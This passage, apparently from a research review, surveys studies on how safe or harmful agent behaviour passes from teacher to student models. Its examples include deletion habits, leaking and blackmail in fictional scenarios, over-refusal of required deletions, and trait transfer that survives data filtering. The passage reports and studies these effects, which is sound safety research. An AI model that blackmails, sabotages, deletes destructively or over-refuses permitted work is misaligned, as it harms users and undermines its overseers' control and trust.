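The same action can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. Deleting a file is fine if the user has a copy and disastrous if not. The final outcome can also hide an unsafe step, for example when an agent types a password into a fake website before finishing the task on the real one. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, therefore check every step of a trace $\tau$:

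$$r(\tau)=r_c(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[(s_t,a_t)\notin\mathcal{H}\big]$$

The first factor, $r_c$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the task the agent completed. $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of forbidden events, and each factor in the product is 1 if the action $a_t$, taken when the computer is in state $s_t$, avoids them and 0 if it doesn't. The score is zero if the agent takes a single forbidden step or refuses to start a harmless task.

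### A teacher trained to delete

The best-controlled experiment on transferring a habit of action between models used a harmful one, a tendency to delete things. Dang and colleagues created the teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, such as handling a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "delet", "purg" and "clean". They trained the student only on the remaining plans, which numbered between 64 and 245 depending on the run.

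The table shows how often (%) students of the 8B Llama teacher chose a destructive action first on the 100 ambiguous tasks, where deletion was possible but not required.

| Student | Before training | Average after training | Three training runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 | 35.5 | 59.8, 8.8, 37.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 16.6 | 28.0, 21.8, 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 | 25.5 | 35.4, 3.6, 37.4 |

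The 8B Llama student learned a preference for deletion from plans that contained no deletion, an effect related to subliminal learning. The evidence that the preference also transferred to Qwen is much weaker. One of the three Qwen students became far less destructive, and the results vary so much between runs that the standard error of the average is about 11 points, larger than the average rise of 9.3 points.

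In an earlier, smaller test with shell commands, the teacher habitually tried `chmod` first, which changes file permissions. The Qwen student's rate of doing the same rose from 0% to 45%, a large change, but the test had only 20 tasks.

In the environment where commands took effect, the agent had up to eight turns and unrestricted use of read-only tools. The 8B Llama student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, up from 6.4% before training. Every teacher and student in this environment was a Llama model, so it is unknown whether a Qwen student would have done the same.

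A developer could easily have missed the change. The student's scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed within three points of the original model's. When the prompt forbade destructive actions, students in nearly every condition took them no more than 3% of the time. The destructive behaviour appeared mostly when the instructions left the choice open.

### What the control students add

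The format-matched control student, whose teacher had learned to use reversible tools on the same 150 tasks, chose a destructive action first on 6.9% of the ambiguous tasks. The student of a third teacher, trained on random harmless tasks, did so on 16.4%.

Both figures are well above the original 1.2%, although neither teacher had learned to delete. The likely cause is that the teachers' plans were short. The fine-tuned teachers wrote around 9 to 14 words and called about one tool, whereas the original model wrote about 65 words and called three or four. A student that copies the short plans commits to an action immediately, and that action is sometimes destructive.

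When agents could investigate before acting, this general effect almost disappeared. The two control students took a destructive action first in about 5% of cases, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the student of the deleting teacher did so in 24.9%.

The controls further weaken the Qwen result. Training on plans from the teacher with random tasks raised the Llama student's rate by 15.2 points, more than the Qwen student's rise. The Qwen student had no control of its own, so its rise could come from the format alone.

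For the Llama students, stricter filtering did not help. The researchers had another model, Qwen2.5-14B, check the 1,200 plans in the filtered data for any hint of disposal, and it removed one. Students trained on the remaining plans chose destruction first 41.8% of the time on average, slightly more often than before. In one run, removing that plan raised the rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, which suggests how much these results vary between training runs.

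The researchers could not find what transmits the destructive habit from teacher to student. The filter might be responsible, since it discarded between 39% and 84% of the 8B teacher's plans, and the set of prompts that remained could contain information that no single plan does. But 14B and 32B Qwen models trained on plans from copies of themselves also became more destructive, even though the filter had kept most of that data.

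### A teacher that prefers reversible actions

Dang and colleagues also tested for a shift in the safer direction, using students of the control teacher with reversible tools. They gave these students the 20 tasks that required deletion, such as removing a confirmed botnet account when removal is mandatory under the policy. The students took a reversible action on 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The rates were similar across the three runs, at 76%, 88% and 84%.

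The filter had removed only destructive plans, so the students had probably seen the reversible tools in use and may just have been imitating what they saw. A developer who wants a cautious agent wouldn't mind that, since they would demonstrate caution openly. The bigger problem is that the students were wrong on these tasks, because archiving an account that policy says to delete is an agent's version of over-refusal.

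The cautious teacher also did not make its students safer on the ambiguous tasks, which called for caution. The students chose a destructive action first slightly more often than the original model, and 11.2% of their executed episodes ended in permanent destruction, compared with 6.4% for the original. The original model was already so careful that there was little to improve, and the short format made the students less careful. Teacher and student were again both Llama models.

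### Tool traces from Gemini and Claude

In a larger experiment that did cross model families, Dixit (2026, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*) trained Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 traces, most of them written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one set, some steps were harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. A second set contained the same traces after Gemini had removed those steps. For a third, Gemini wrote harmless traces from the start. Dixit then put the trained models in a fictional workplace where they could leak confidential information, and sampled 1,000 responses from each.

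| Training data | Leaked information (%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 4.6 |
| Gemini's traces with harmful steps | 24.9 |
| The same traces without the harmful steps | 24.6 |
| Gemini's traces, harmless from the start | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces, harmless from the start | 11.0 |
| ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3 |

Removing the harmful steps made no difference, which agrees with what Dang and colleagues found when filtering. The last three rows are more worrying for a developer who hopes to transfer good behaviour, because harmless traces from two commercial models still made the student two to three times as likely to leak.

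Dixit attributes the difference between Gemini and Claude to the models' own tendencies. The evidence for this is weak, because the two confidence intervals nearly overlap and don't account for variation between training runs, which was enormous in Dang and colleagues' experiment. All 1,000 responses also came from a single scenario.

The traces contained tool calls with no reasoning in between, so the student may have learned to act without thinking first, much as Dang and colleagues' control students did. Dixit had no traces written by Llama itself to separate this effect from the teacher's. The damage was also narrow, since the students showed no scheming in the other tests and blackmail stayed below 3%.

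### Whether chat refusals carry over to actions

Refusals in chat are much easier to collect than traces, so a developer might train the student on those and hope that it also refuses as an agent. Tests of models that already refuse in chat give some idea of whether it would. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 384 harmful requests in plain chat, then matching requests with tools available, such as one that makes a bank transfer. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call was 10% for Command R 7B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 29% for Mistral 7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B.

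The second version of each request named particular tools, so some of this may come from the wording. Command R had the lowest figure, calling a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

A model can refuse and comply in the same exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes refused in their final message after making the forbidden tool call. In about a third of the 17,420 interactions, the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, and this still happened 219 times. A developer who reads only the text would count those exchanges as safe.

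In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these examples involved a tool. They then gave the models new harmful requests and a tool that fetches a web page. The rate of harmful calls fell by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 (another Llama model) and 61.5 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and all three still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

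The other four models did worse. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also dropped to 80.7% on harmless ones. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating the start of a tool call. Nawal and colleagues ran each model once with one recipe, so better settings might have improved some of these results. In these runs, chat refusals carried over to actions in some students, while others stopped using the tool properly.

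A model that doesn't call the tool may still give a harmful answer. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B used the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it answered another 59.5% harmfully from its own knowledge.

### Claude's refusals in other companies' agents

The alternative is to demonstrate refusals on agent tasks. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentAlign* that GPT-4o-mini and an early Gemini 2.0 Flash refused about 90% or more of harmful chat requests but under 20% of harmful agent tasks. They therefore built training data for agents from 240 outlines of harmful activity, each a short chain of steps such as searching the web, downloading a file and running it. A language model turned each chain into harmful tasks and into harmless ones that used the same tools for a different purpose, so a student model can't tell the two apart by the tools alone.

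Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless tasks in a simulated environment. The researchers discarded harmful tasks that Claude agreed to do and harmless ones that Mistral refused. Adding 4,010 examples from two public collections brought the total to 18,749. They tested three student models on AgentHarm, which has 176 openly malicious tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The table gives percentages before and after training, with Claude's results for comparison.

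| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 |
| Functionary (Llama 3.1 8B) | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.4 | 15.9 | 68.6 |

This is the best evidence that safe agent behaviour can transfer from one model family to another. Two of the three students refused harmful tasks as often as Claude, within sampling error, and all three refused fewer harmless tasks than Claude. The Qwen and Llama students also got better at the harmless tasks.

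The refusals were responsible for the gain in safety. When Zhang and colleagues left the harmful tasks out of the Qwen student's data, the student went back to completing them almost as well as before. Leaving out the harmless tasks instead cut its score on harmless tasks from 64.2% to about 35%.

The experiments didn't compare Claude's refusals with ones the students had written themselves, and for Ministral that comparison might not have been possible. A prompt telling Ministral to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal rate from 0.0% to only 0.6%. A method such as ThinkSafe, which relies on this kind of instruction, would therefore have had almost no refusals to collect unless a blunter instruction worked. After Ministral was trained on Claude's refusals, the same prompt raised its refusal rate from 79.5% to 88.6%, but with the prompt it also refused 18.2% of harmless tasks.

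Refusal is the easiest safe behaviour for an agent to copy because it comes at the start, consists of text, and ends the task. When the student models did not refuse, they still scored about 50% on the harmful tasks, so the training had mainly changed whether they started them.

### Care in the middle of a harmless task

Many dangers arise after an agent has rightly agreed to a task. Kang and colleagues took ordinary computer tasks and added a hazard to each, such as a fake website, a misleading pop-up or a document containing malicious instructions, but ensured the agent could still finish safely. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on traces of ordinary tasks, tasks completed while avoiding a hazard, and refusals of harmful requests.

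After SFT, the model completed 49.7% of tasks on OSWorld, a general test of computer use, and avoided harm in 66.3% of cases on OS-BLIND, in which ordinary-looking instructions lead to harm. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised the OSWorld completion rate to 54.2% and lowered the OS-BLIND harm-avoidance rate only to 64.3%, so the safe behaviour persisted through further training that didn't reward it.

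Most of the improvement on OS-BLIND came from the refusals, though this may partly reflect the measure, since an agent that stops work also avoids the harm. The traces with hazards mainly helped the model stay useful at a similar level of safety. Kang and colleagues compared kinds of demonstration, not teachers, so their results help a developer decide what to demonstrate but not which model should provide the demonstrations.

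Slutzky and colleagues used a teacher from a different model family than the student and tested whether the teacher's caution carried over to new tasks. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, filled in customer records in a web browser. They ran it both without safety rules in its prompt and with rules such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The student, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on traces from one of these two versions and never saw the rules. It trained on 24 types of task, and the researchers held back six more for testing.

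The researchers measured how often the student's next action differed from the teacher's. On the types of task it had practised, the student differed from the careful teacher on 16.5% of actions and from the other teacher on 15.8%. On new types of task, it differed on 25.9% and 16.9%. These are averages over eight runs, so the gap on new tasks is unlikely to be chance. The student had learned to fill in unfamiliar forms, but it was worse at predicting what a careful agent would do with them.

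Slutzky and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from safety itself, because the safe action depends on the task in a more complicated way than the merely effective one. A few examples are therefore less useful for working out the safe action in a new case. They prove a version of this for a simple class of control problems, where a small change in the goal can require a much larger change in the best safe strategy than in the best strategy that ignores safety.

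The browser experiment's numbers look like stronger support than they are. An action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's character for character. The careful teacher's actions included written warnings, so a student that gave the right warning in different words would have been marked wrong. The test also gave the student the teacher's history at every step, so it doesn't show how often the student would break a rule when working alone. If the finding holds, though, a developer should test an agent on types of task that the demonstrations didn't include, because a good result on familiar ones would hide the problem.

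### Demonstrations that explain the choice

Anthropic researchers ran into a similar problem with Claude. In fictional tests, a model acting as an agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 10,000 demonstrations of Claude resisting very similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

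They then regenerated the demonstrations with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. Claude acted as it had before, but now explained why the harmful option was wrong. Training on these demonstrations reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

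Three million tokens of a different kind of demonstration matched the result of 85 million tokens of the test-like cases. In the smaller dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude gives it without using tools or facing any temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate, much broader audit of its behaviour, where the test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, rarely blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

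The quality of the answers mattered more than the advice format. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, barely better than with no training.

These results also qualify the evidence on chat refusals. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misconduct largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Yet training on chat corrected much of the misconduct when the answers explained the reasons for a choice. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises also helped slightly, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises.

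Teacher and student were both Claude models, so the study can't show that the advice would work on a Llama or Qwen student. One reason for doubt is its finding that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to a character it had already learned. A student from another family would not have that character to build on. The closest test is De la Fuente and Conmy's study of a Qwen model, which did become less self-interested after training on Claude's responses.

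## Behaviour that passes on without being demonstrated

Dang and colleagues' Llama students became more destructive after training on plans that deleted nothing. If students can pick up behaviour that their training data doesn't show, a developer who uses another company's model only to write mathematics answers for training may also be changing how the student treats people. That change could be an improvement if the teacher behaves well. Early research suggested that this kind of transfer happens only between models with the same starting weights. Several experiments in 2026 also found it between model families, though not for every trait or every pair of models.

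### Numbers from a model that loves owls

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that didn't fit a strict format, so that only numbers remained. They then trained a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these numbers. The student preferred owls much more often than a control student trained on numbers from the uninstructed model.

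The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and when the training data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers. Bad behaviour passed on in the same way. One teacher had learned to write insecure code and had become misaligned more generally. The researchers kept only its correct solutions to reasoning problems and removed any that looked misaligned, but the student trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

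Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on a teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about, if both models started with the same weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out the core of the argument. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that extra training made to the teacher's weights, and let $J$ record how fast each output on the training prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, and the overlap between the two changes is

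$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on those outputs.

Suppose a model has only two weights. It outputs their sum, and the first weight also sets how much it likes owls. Owl training raises the teacher's first weight, and therefore its output, by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights can match that output by raising both weights by 0.05, since both affect it equally. The student then gains half of the teacher's added liking for owls, although it was trained only on a number. In a different model, the weight that controls the liking for owls might have no effect on the output, or the opposite effect, so matching the teacher's number would not make that model like owls more.

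The proof covers only the first step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* points out that later steps may stop following the teacher's direction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) argues that a pull towards the teacher persists through longer training, hidden by noise in any single step but adding up over many.

The experiments matched the theorem's condition. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only different models that affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. A developer could reasonably conclude that using a teacher from another family avoids this problem but also prevents good traits from passing on in this way.

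### An uneven effect within one family

Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma-3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But after training on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students named those animals less often than the controls did. A simple classifier could hardly tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a filter would have had little to detect.

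Weakened refusals can also pass between copies of a model. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a teacher's refusals by altering its internal activations, then had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher gave harmful answers to 92% of 100 harmful requests. Its student did so for 60%, compared with 6% for a control student. The figures for Llama-2-7B were 97%, 33% and 2%. With a milder alteration, the Llama teacher's rate was 45%, but its student's was 5%. The researchers filtered out garbled answers but not answers that showed signs of the teacher's altered behaviour, so some of the transfer may have come from visible differences in tone.

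*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why this transfer is limited between model families. Instructing a model to love owls works much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and a student trained on the numbers it generates learns to add a similar vector. The owl vector affects which numbers a model generates, but the effect differs between models. Adding OLMo's own trait vectors to its activations made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same traits.

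*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports subliminal learning only in students trained with LoRA, which most of the experiments on safety transfer also use. Full fine-tuning produced none in any of three models. The paper describes the effect as noisy. Small changes in the system prompt can greatly strengthen or weaken it, and it disappears when the training data lacks the usual chat markers.

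### Science answers that change how students treat people

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a disposition could pass from one model family to another through ordinary training data. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios. In one scenario, a change had a two per cent chance of injuring someone. The harm-avoiding version learned to wait until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to go ahead.

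In each ManagerBench scenario, a model in charge of an operation can either pursue its goal or avoid a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher protected people in 56.3% of scenarios, compared with 50.6% for the unaltered model and 24.9% for the harm-accepting teacher. The models' general knowledge and refusal rates hardly differed.

All three teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that every teacher answered correctly, about 7,000 in all. None of the data contained a harmful request or a refusal. They repeated the procedure with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table shows how often (%) each student protected people on ManagerBench. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers.

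| Teacher model | Student | Before training | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
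| Mistral-Small-24B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

The Qwen2.5 student has a different base from its Qwen3 teacher, but both belong to the same developer's line of models, so Ministral and Granite, an IBM model, are stronger evidence of transfer between families. Tang and Yen trained the Qwen2.5 and Granite students twice more with different random seeds, and the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. The table shows the largest gap from the three runs for each of these students, but the effect is well established.

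The Mistral teachers had much less influence than the Qwen teachers. Their rates of harm avoidance were 26.8 points apart, not far below the 31.4 points for the Qwen teachers, so the smaller gap can't account for most of the difference in influence. The researchers didn't find the cause.

In one scenario, a delivery company's AI could halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed nearly the same advantages and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose speed, partly because other companies had accepted similar risks. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safer routes because it treated even a small chance of injury as a serious ethical concern.

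The gap between the two students overstates how much good the harm-avoiding teacher did. Training on the unaltered Qwen teacher's answers had already raised Granite's harm avoidance by 20.6 points, and the harm-avoiding version added only 6.9 more. For Qwen2.5, the corresponding gains were 10.3 and 13.2 points. Some of the added caution was also misplaced. When only property was at risk, Granite originally pursued its goal in 94.7% of scenarios, but in 81.7% after training by the harm-avoiding teacher. This resembles the over-refusal that often accompanies training on refusals.

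On the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, no teacher's students were consistently safer than another's. Qwen2.5's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 12.5% to between 20.5% and 22.0%, whichever of the three Qwen teachers it learned from. But the teachers themselves barely differed on these tests, so the experiment can't show whether a tendency to refuse would transfer through science answers.

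### The words on which two teachers differ

To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, which are tokens that the teacher that wrote the answer would choose at that position but the other teacher would not. These made up about 2% of the text, and most were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

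They then trained new students with those positions excluded from the loss. The gap in Granite fell from 23.5 points to 9.5, well below all three of its earlier results. Excluding the same number of random positions instead gave a gap of 26.1. In Qwen2.5, the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6, which could be chance, since one of the repeat runs had a gap of 18.7 with nothing excluded. Neither student lost a significant amount of accuracy on science questions.

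The effect persisted when another model rewrote the answers. The untrained Qwen2.5, Ministral and Granite models each paraphrased the Qwen teachers' answers, and students of the harm-avoiding teacher still protected people more often in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. The gap was smaller for some students when they trained on their own rewrites. Granite's gap was 7.3 points with its own rewrites and 22.2 with Qwen2.5's, and Ministral's fell to 3.7 points with its own. Having the student rewrite the answers can protect its existing abilities, but it may also remove some of the teacher's disposition, whether good or bad.

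Later safety training did not reliably repair the damage. Fine-tuning students of the unaltered and harm-accepting Qwen teachers on 5,000 responses labelled as safe in a public collection lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in every student and raised the attack success rate on HarmBench to at least 60%. Preference training with DPO on the same prompts worked much better, raising harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student from 28.0% to 65.5%. The unaltered teacher's Granite student reached 72.5%, so the gap between them shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0. Between the Qwen2.5 students, it shrank only from 14.6 points to 12.8.

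### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind encountered a similar problem when removing unwanted behaviour from Gemini. Developers often delete fine-tuning examples that show the behaviour, but this works surprisingly badly. The team studied three traits of a fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash: blackmail in a contrived test, denial that the year was 2026, and expressions of distress when a user kept saying its answers were wrong.

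To find where the traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and changed only which model answered them. One set kept the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. The researchers then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers but not when the other models did. The prompts and the student were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the answers. The students' scores roughly followed their teachers' scores, but students were less confused about the date than their teachers and blackmailed more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights despite the shared name, so subliminal learning as the theorem describes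 it can't explain the result.

The team then looked for the answers that mattered. Either Gemini's or Olmo's answer involved role-play for 540 of the prompts, and mentioned a date for 734. The researchers tried each of these small groups in several ways:

| Answers in the small group | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | absent |
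| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | still present |

The pattern was the same for blackmail with the role-play prompts and for date confusion with the date prompts. Deleting the prompts removes Gemini's examples but gives the student no others. When the student is later given a role-play scenario, it has to generalise from the remaining 9,460 answers, all of which Gemini wrote. Replacing the answers gives the student 540 examples of another way to respond. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays along with scenarios, and that students learn this willingness rather than blackmail itself.

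Many other groups of answers affected blackmail too. The blackmail rate rose even when Gemini's answers were used only for 89 prompts where one of the models refused, with Olmo's used everywhere else. Date confusion was more predictable than blackmail and rose steadily with the share of answers that Gemini wrote. The blackmail results also depend partly on ability, because the fully trained Olmo model almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than other students, and was the least likely to use it after noticing it.

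Distress, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual training prompts to Olmo's, and which model answered them made little difference.

### Blackmail and distress in public models

The researcher who tested whether political censorship passes from Qwen to Llama also repeated this work with public models. The teacher for the blackmail experiment was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed someone in nearly every trial of Anthropic's scenario when given a goal that conflicted with the company's. It answered 20,000 prompts like those in Olmo's training data. The student was a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA that had already been trained for chat.

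Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from 4.7% to 25.8%, ranging from 21% to 31% across three training runs. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmailed, lowered it to 8.7%. This supports Google DeepMind's finding in a case where teacher and student clearly come from different families.

However, the base version of Qwen3.5-9B learned almost no blackmail from the same teacher, with a rate of at most 1%. The base model's poor tool use is a doubtful explanation, because both students used tools inconsistently and engaged with the scenario. Llama-3.2-3B reached at most 3%, though it was probably too small to follow the scenario.

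Qwen expressed more distress after training on answers from Gemma 3 27B, a model that often expresses despair when a user keeps rejecting its answers. This happened even though a language model had first removed every example with detectable negative emotion. Qwen's distress averaged 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 10, higher than that of a student trained on Llama's answers. A stricter filter removed twice as many examples but lowered the average only to 0.63. Most of the distressed answers scored only 1 or 2, but a few were severe.

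The result conflicts with Google DeepMind's finding that the teacher made little difference to distress. Both experiments used prompts from Olmo's training data, but the teachers and students differed, and neither shows which difference matters.

### Phantom transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that a favourable attitude towards a person, country or religion can also cross between model families. They instructed a teacher to favour a target while giving short answers to general prompts, then removed answers that referred to the target. Gemma 3's answers influenced GPT-4.1, OLMo, Llama and Qwen students. When asked in various ways for a favourite, Llama-3.1-8B named Ronald Reagan 74% of the time after training on pro-Reagan data, and Qwen3-14B did so 96% of the time, while control students never did. The effect was much weaker for some pairs of student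 and target. Gemma 4 12B named Reagan only 6% of the time, and Qwen3-14B named Catholicism 12% of the time after training on data that favoured it.

More filtering hardly helped. A language model that was told the target and how the researchers had made the data flagged less than 6% of the remaining examples, and removing them didn't stop the transfer. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the effect in most cases but didn't eliminate it. For example, GPT-4.1's rate of naming Reagan fell from 80% to 60%. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, transmitted the attitude better than prompts with few reasonable answers.

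Other researchers doubt that the filters removed every clue. An answer about London or rainy weather might suggest Britain without naming it. Some published examples support this doubt. One answer that passed the original filters for the pro-British data recommended "bin liners" for a party, and another addressed a grieving friend as "love". The stricter filter caught both, but the paraphrased versions of other answers could still contain associations that no single example makes obvious.

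The transfer across families may therefore come from meanings that many models share. Draganov and colleagues suggest this explanation, arguing that different models learn similar associations between topics and ways of writing during pretraining. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes biases that pass to different student models through carefully selected pairs of preferred and rejected answers, whereas number lists would usually fail to transfer them.

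### Faint traces, an inferred character or hidden statistics

The simplest explanation is that filters miss faint traces of a trait. A teacher prone to despair may apologise a little too much in answers that no judge would call distressed, and the student may extend that tendency to harder situations. This fits the role-play results, the stronger transfer through open-ended prompts and the gradual increase in date confusion as Gemini wrote more of the answers. But more obvious traces don't always transfer better. Draganov and colleagues altered the teacher's activations so that its answers openly praised the target, and left those answers unfiltered. Most students adopted the attitude less often with this data than they did with the subtler data.

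Faint traces are harder to imagine in correct answers to science questions, but the divergence tokens offer a possible clue. They included "spread" and "round" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one, and these words also appear in the sentences each teacher had learned to produce. That training may have changed each teacher's word choices, and a teacher with a naturally acquired disposition might not show such changes at all. It's still unclear why a student would connect "hold" in a physics solution with protecting pedestrians.

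Another explanation is that the student infers a character from the thousands of answers it is fine-tuned on, and learns to behave like the sort of assistant that would have written them, even in situations they don't cover. This would explain why deleting a few hundred prompts has so little effect, since the remaining answers suggest the same character. A single "Gemini character" is unlikely, though, because blackmail, date confusion and distress responded differently to the same changes in data. The student can also pick up behaviour without identifying itself as its teacher. When the researcher who repeated the blackmail experiment removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or similar names, the Qwen student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but was just as distressed.

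The third explanation is that the trait passes through statistical patterns that have no meaning outside one set of weights. This best explains the owl experiments. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides further support. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which would be strange if transfer depended on meaning. The explanation fits the imprinted dispositions less well, because they crossed between families and survived rewriting. Patterns tied to one set of weights should fail between families, as the number lists did, and rewriting by a different model should disrupt them.

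Patterns specific to one set of weights therefore probably explain much of the transfer between copies of a model, while shared meanings, in the form of faint traces or an inferred character, probably explain most of the transfer between families. The masking experiment doesn't settle this, because it shows where the signal is but not what it means. A useful test would be to train Granite on number lists written by the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding Qwen teachers. If the gap between the Granite students disappeared, the science answers must have carried something that number lists can't.

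### Passing on a good disposition

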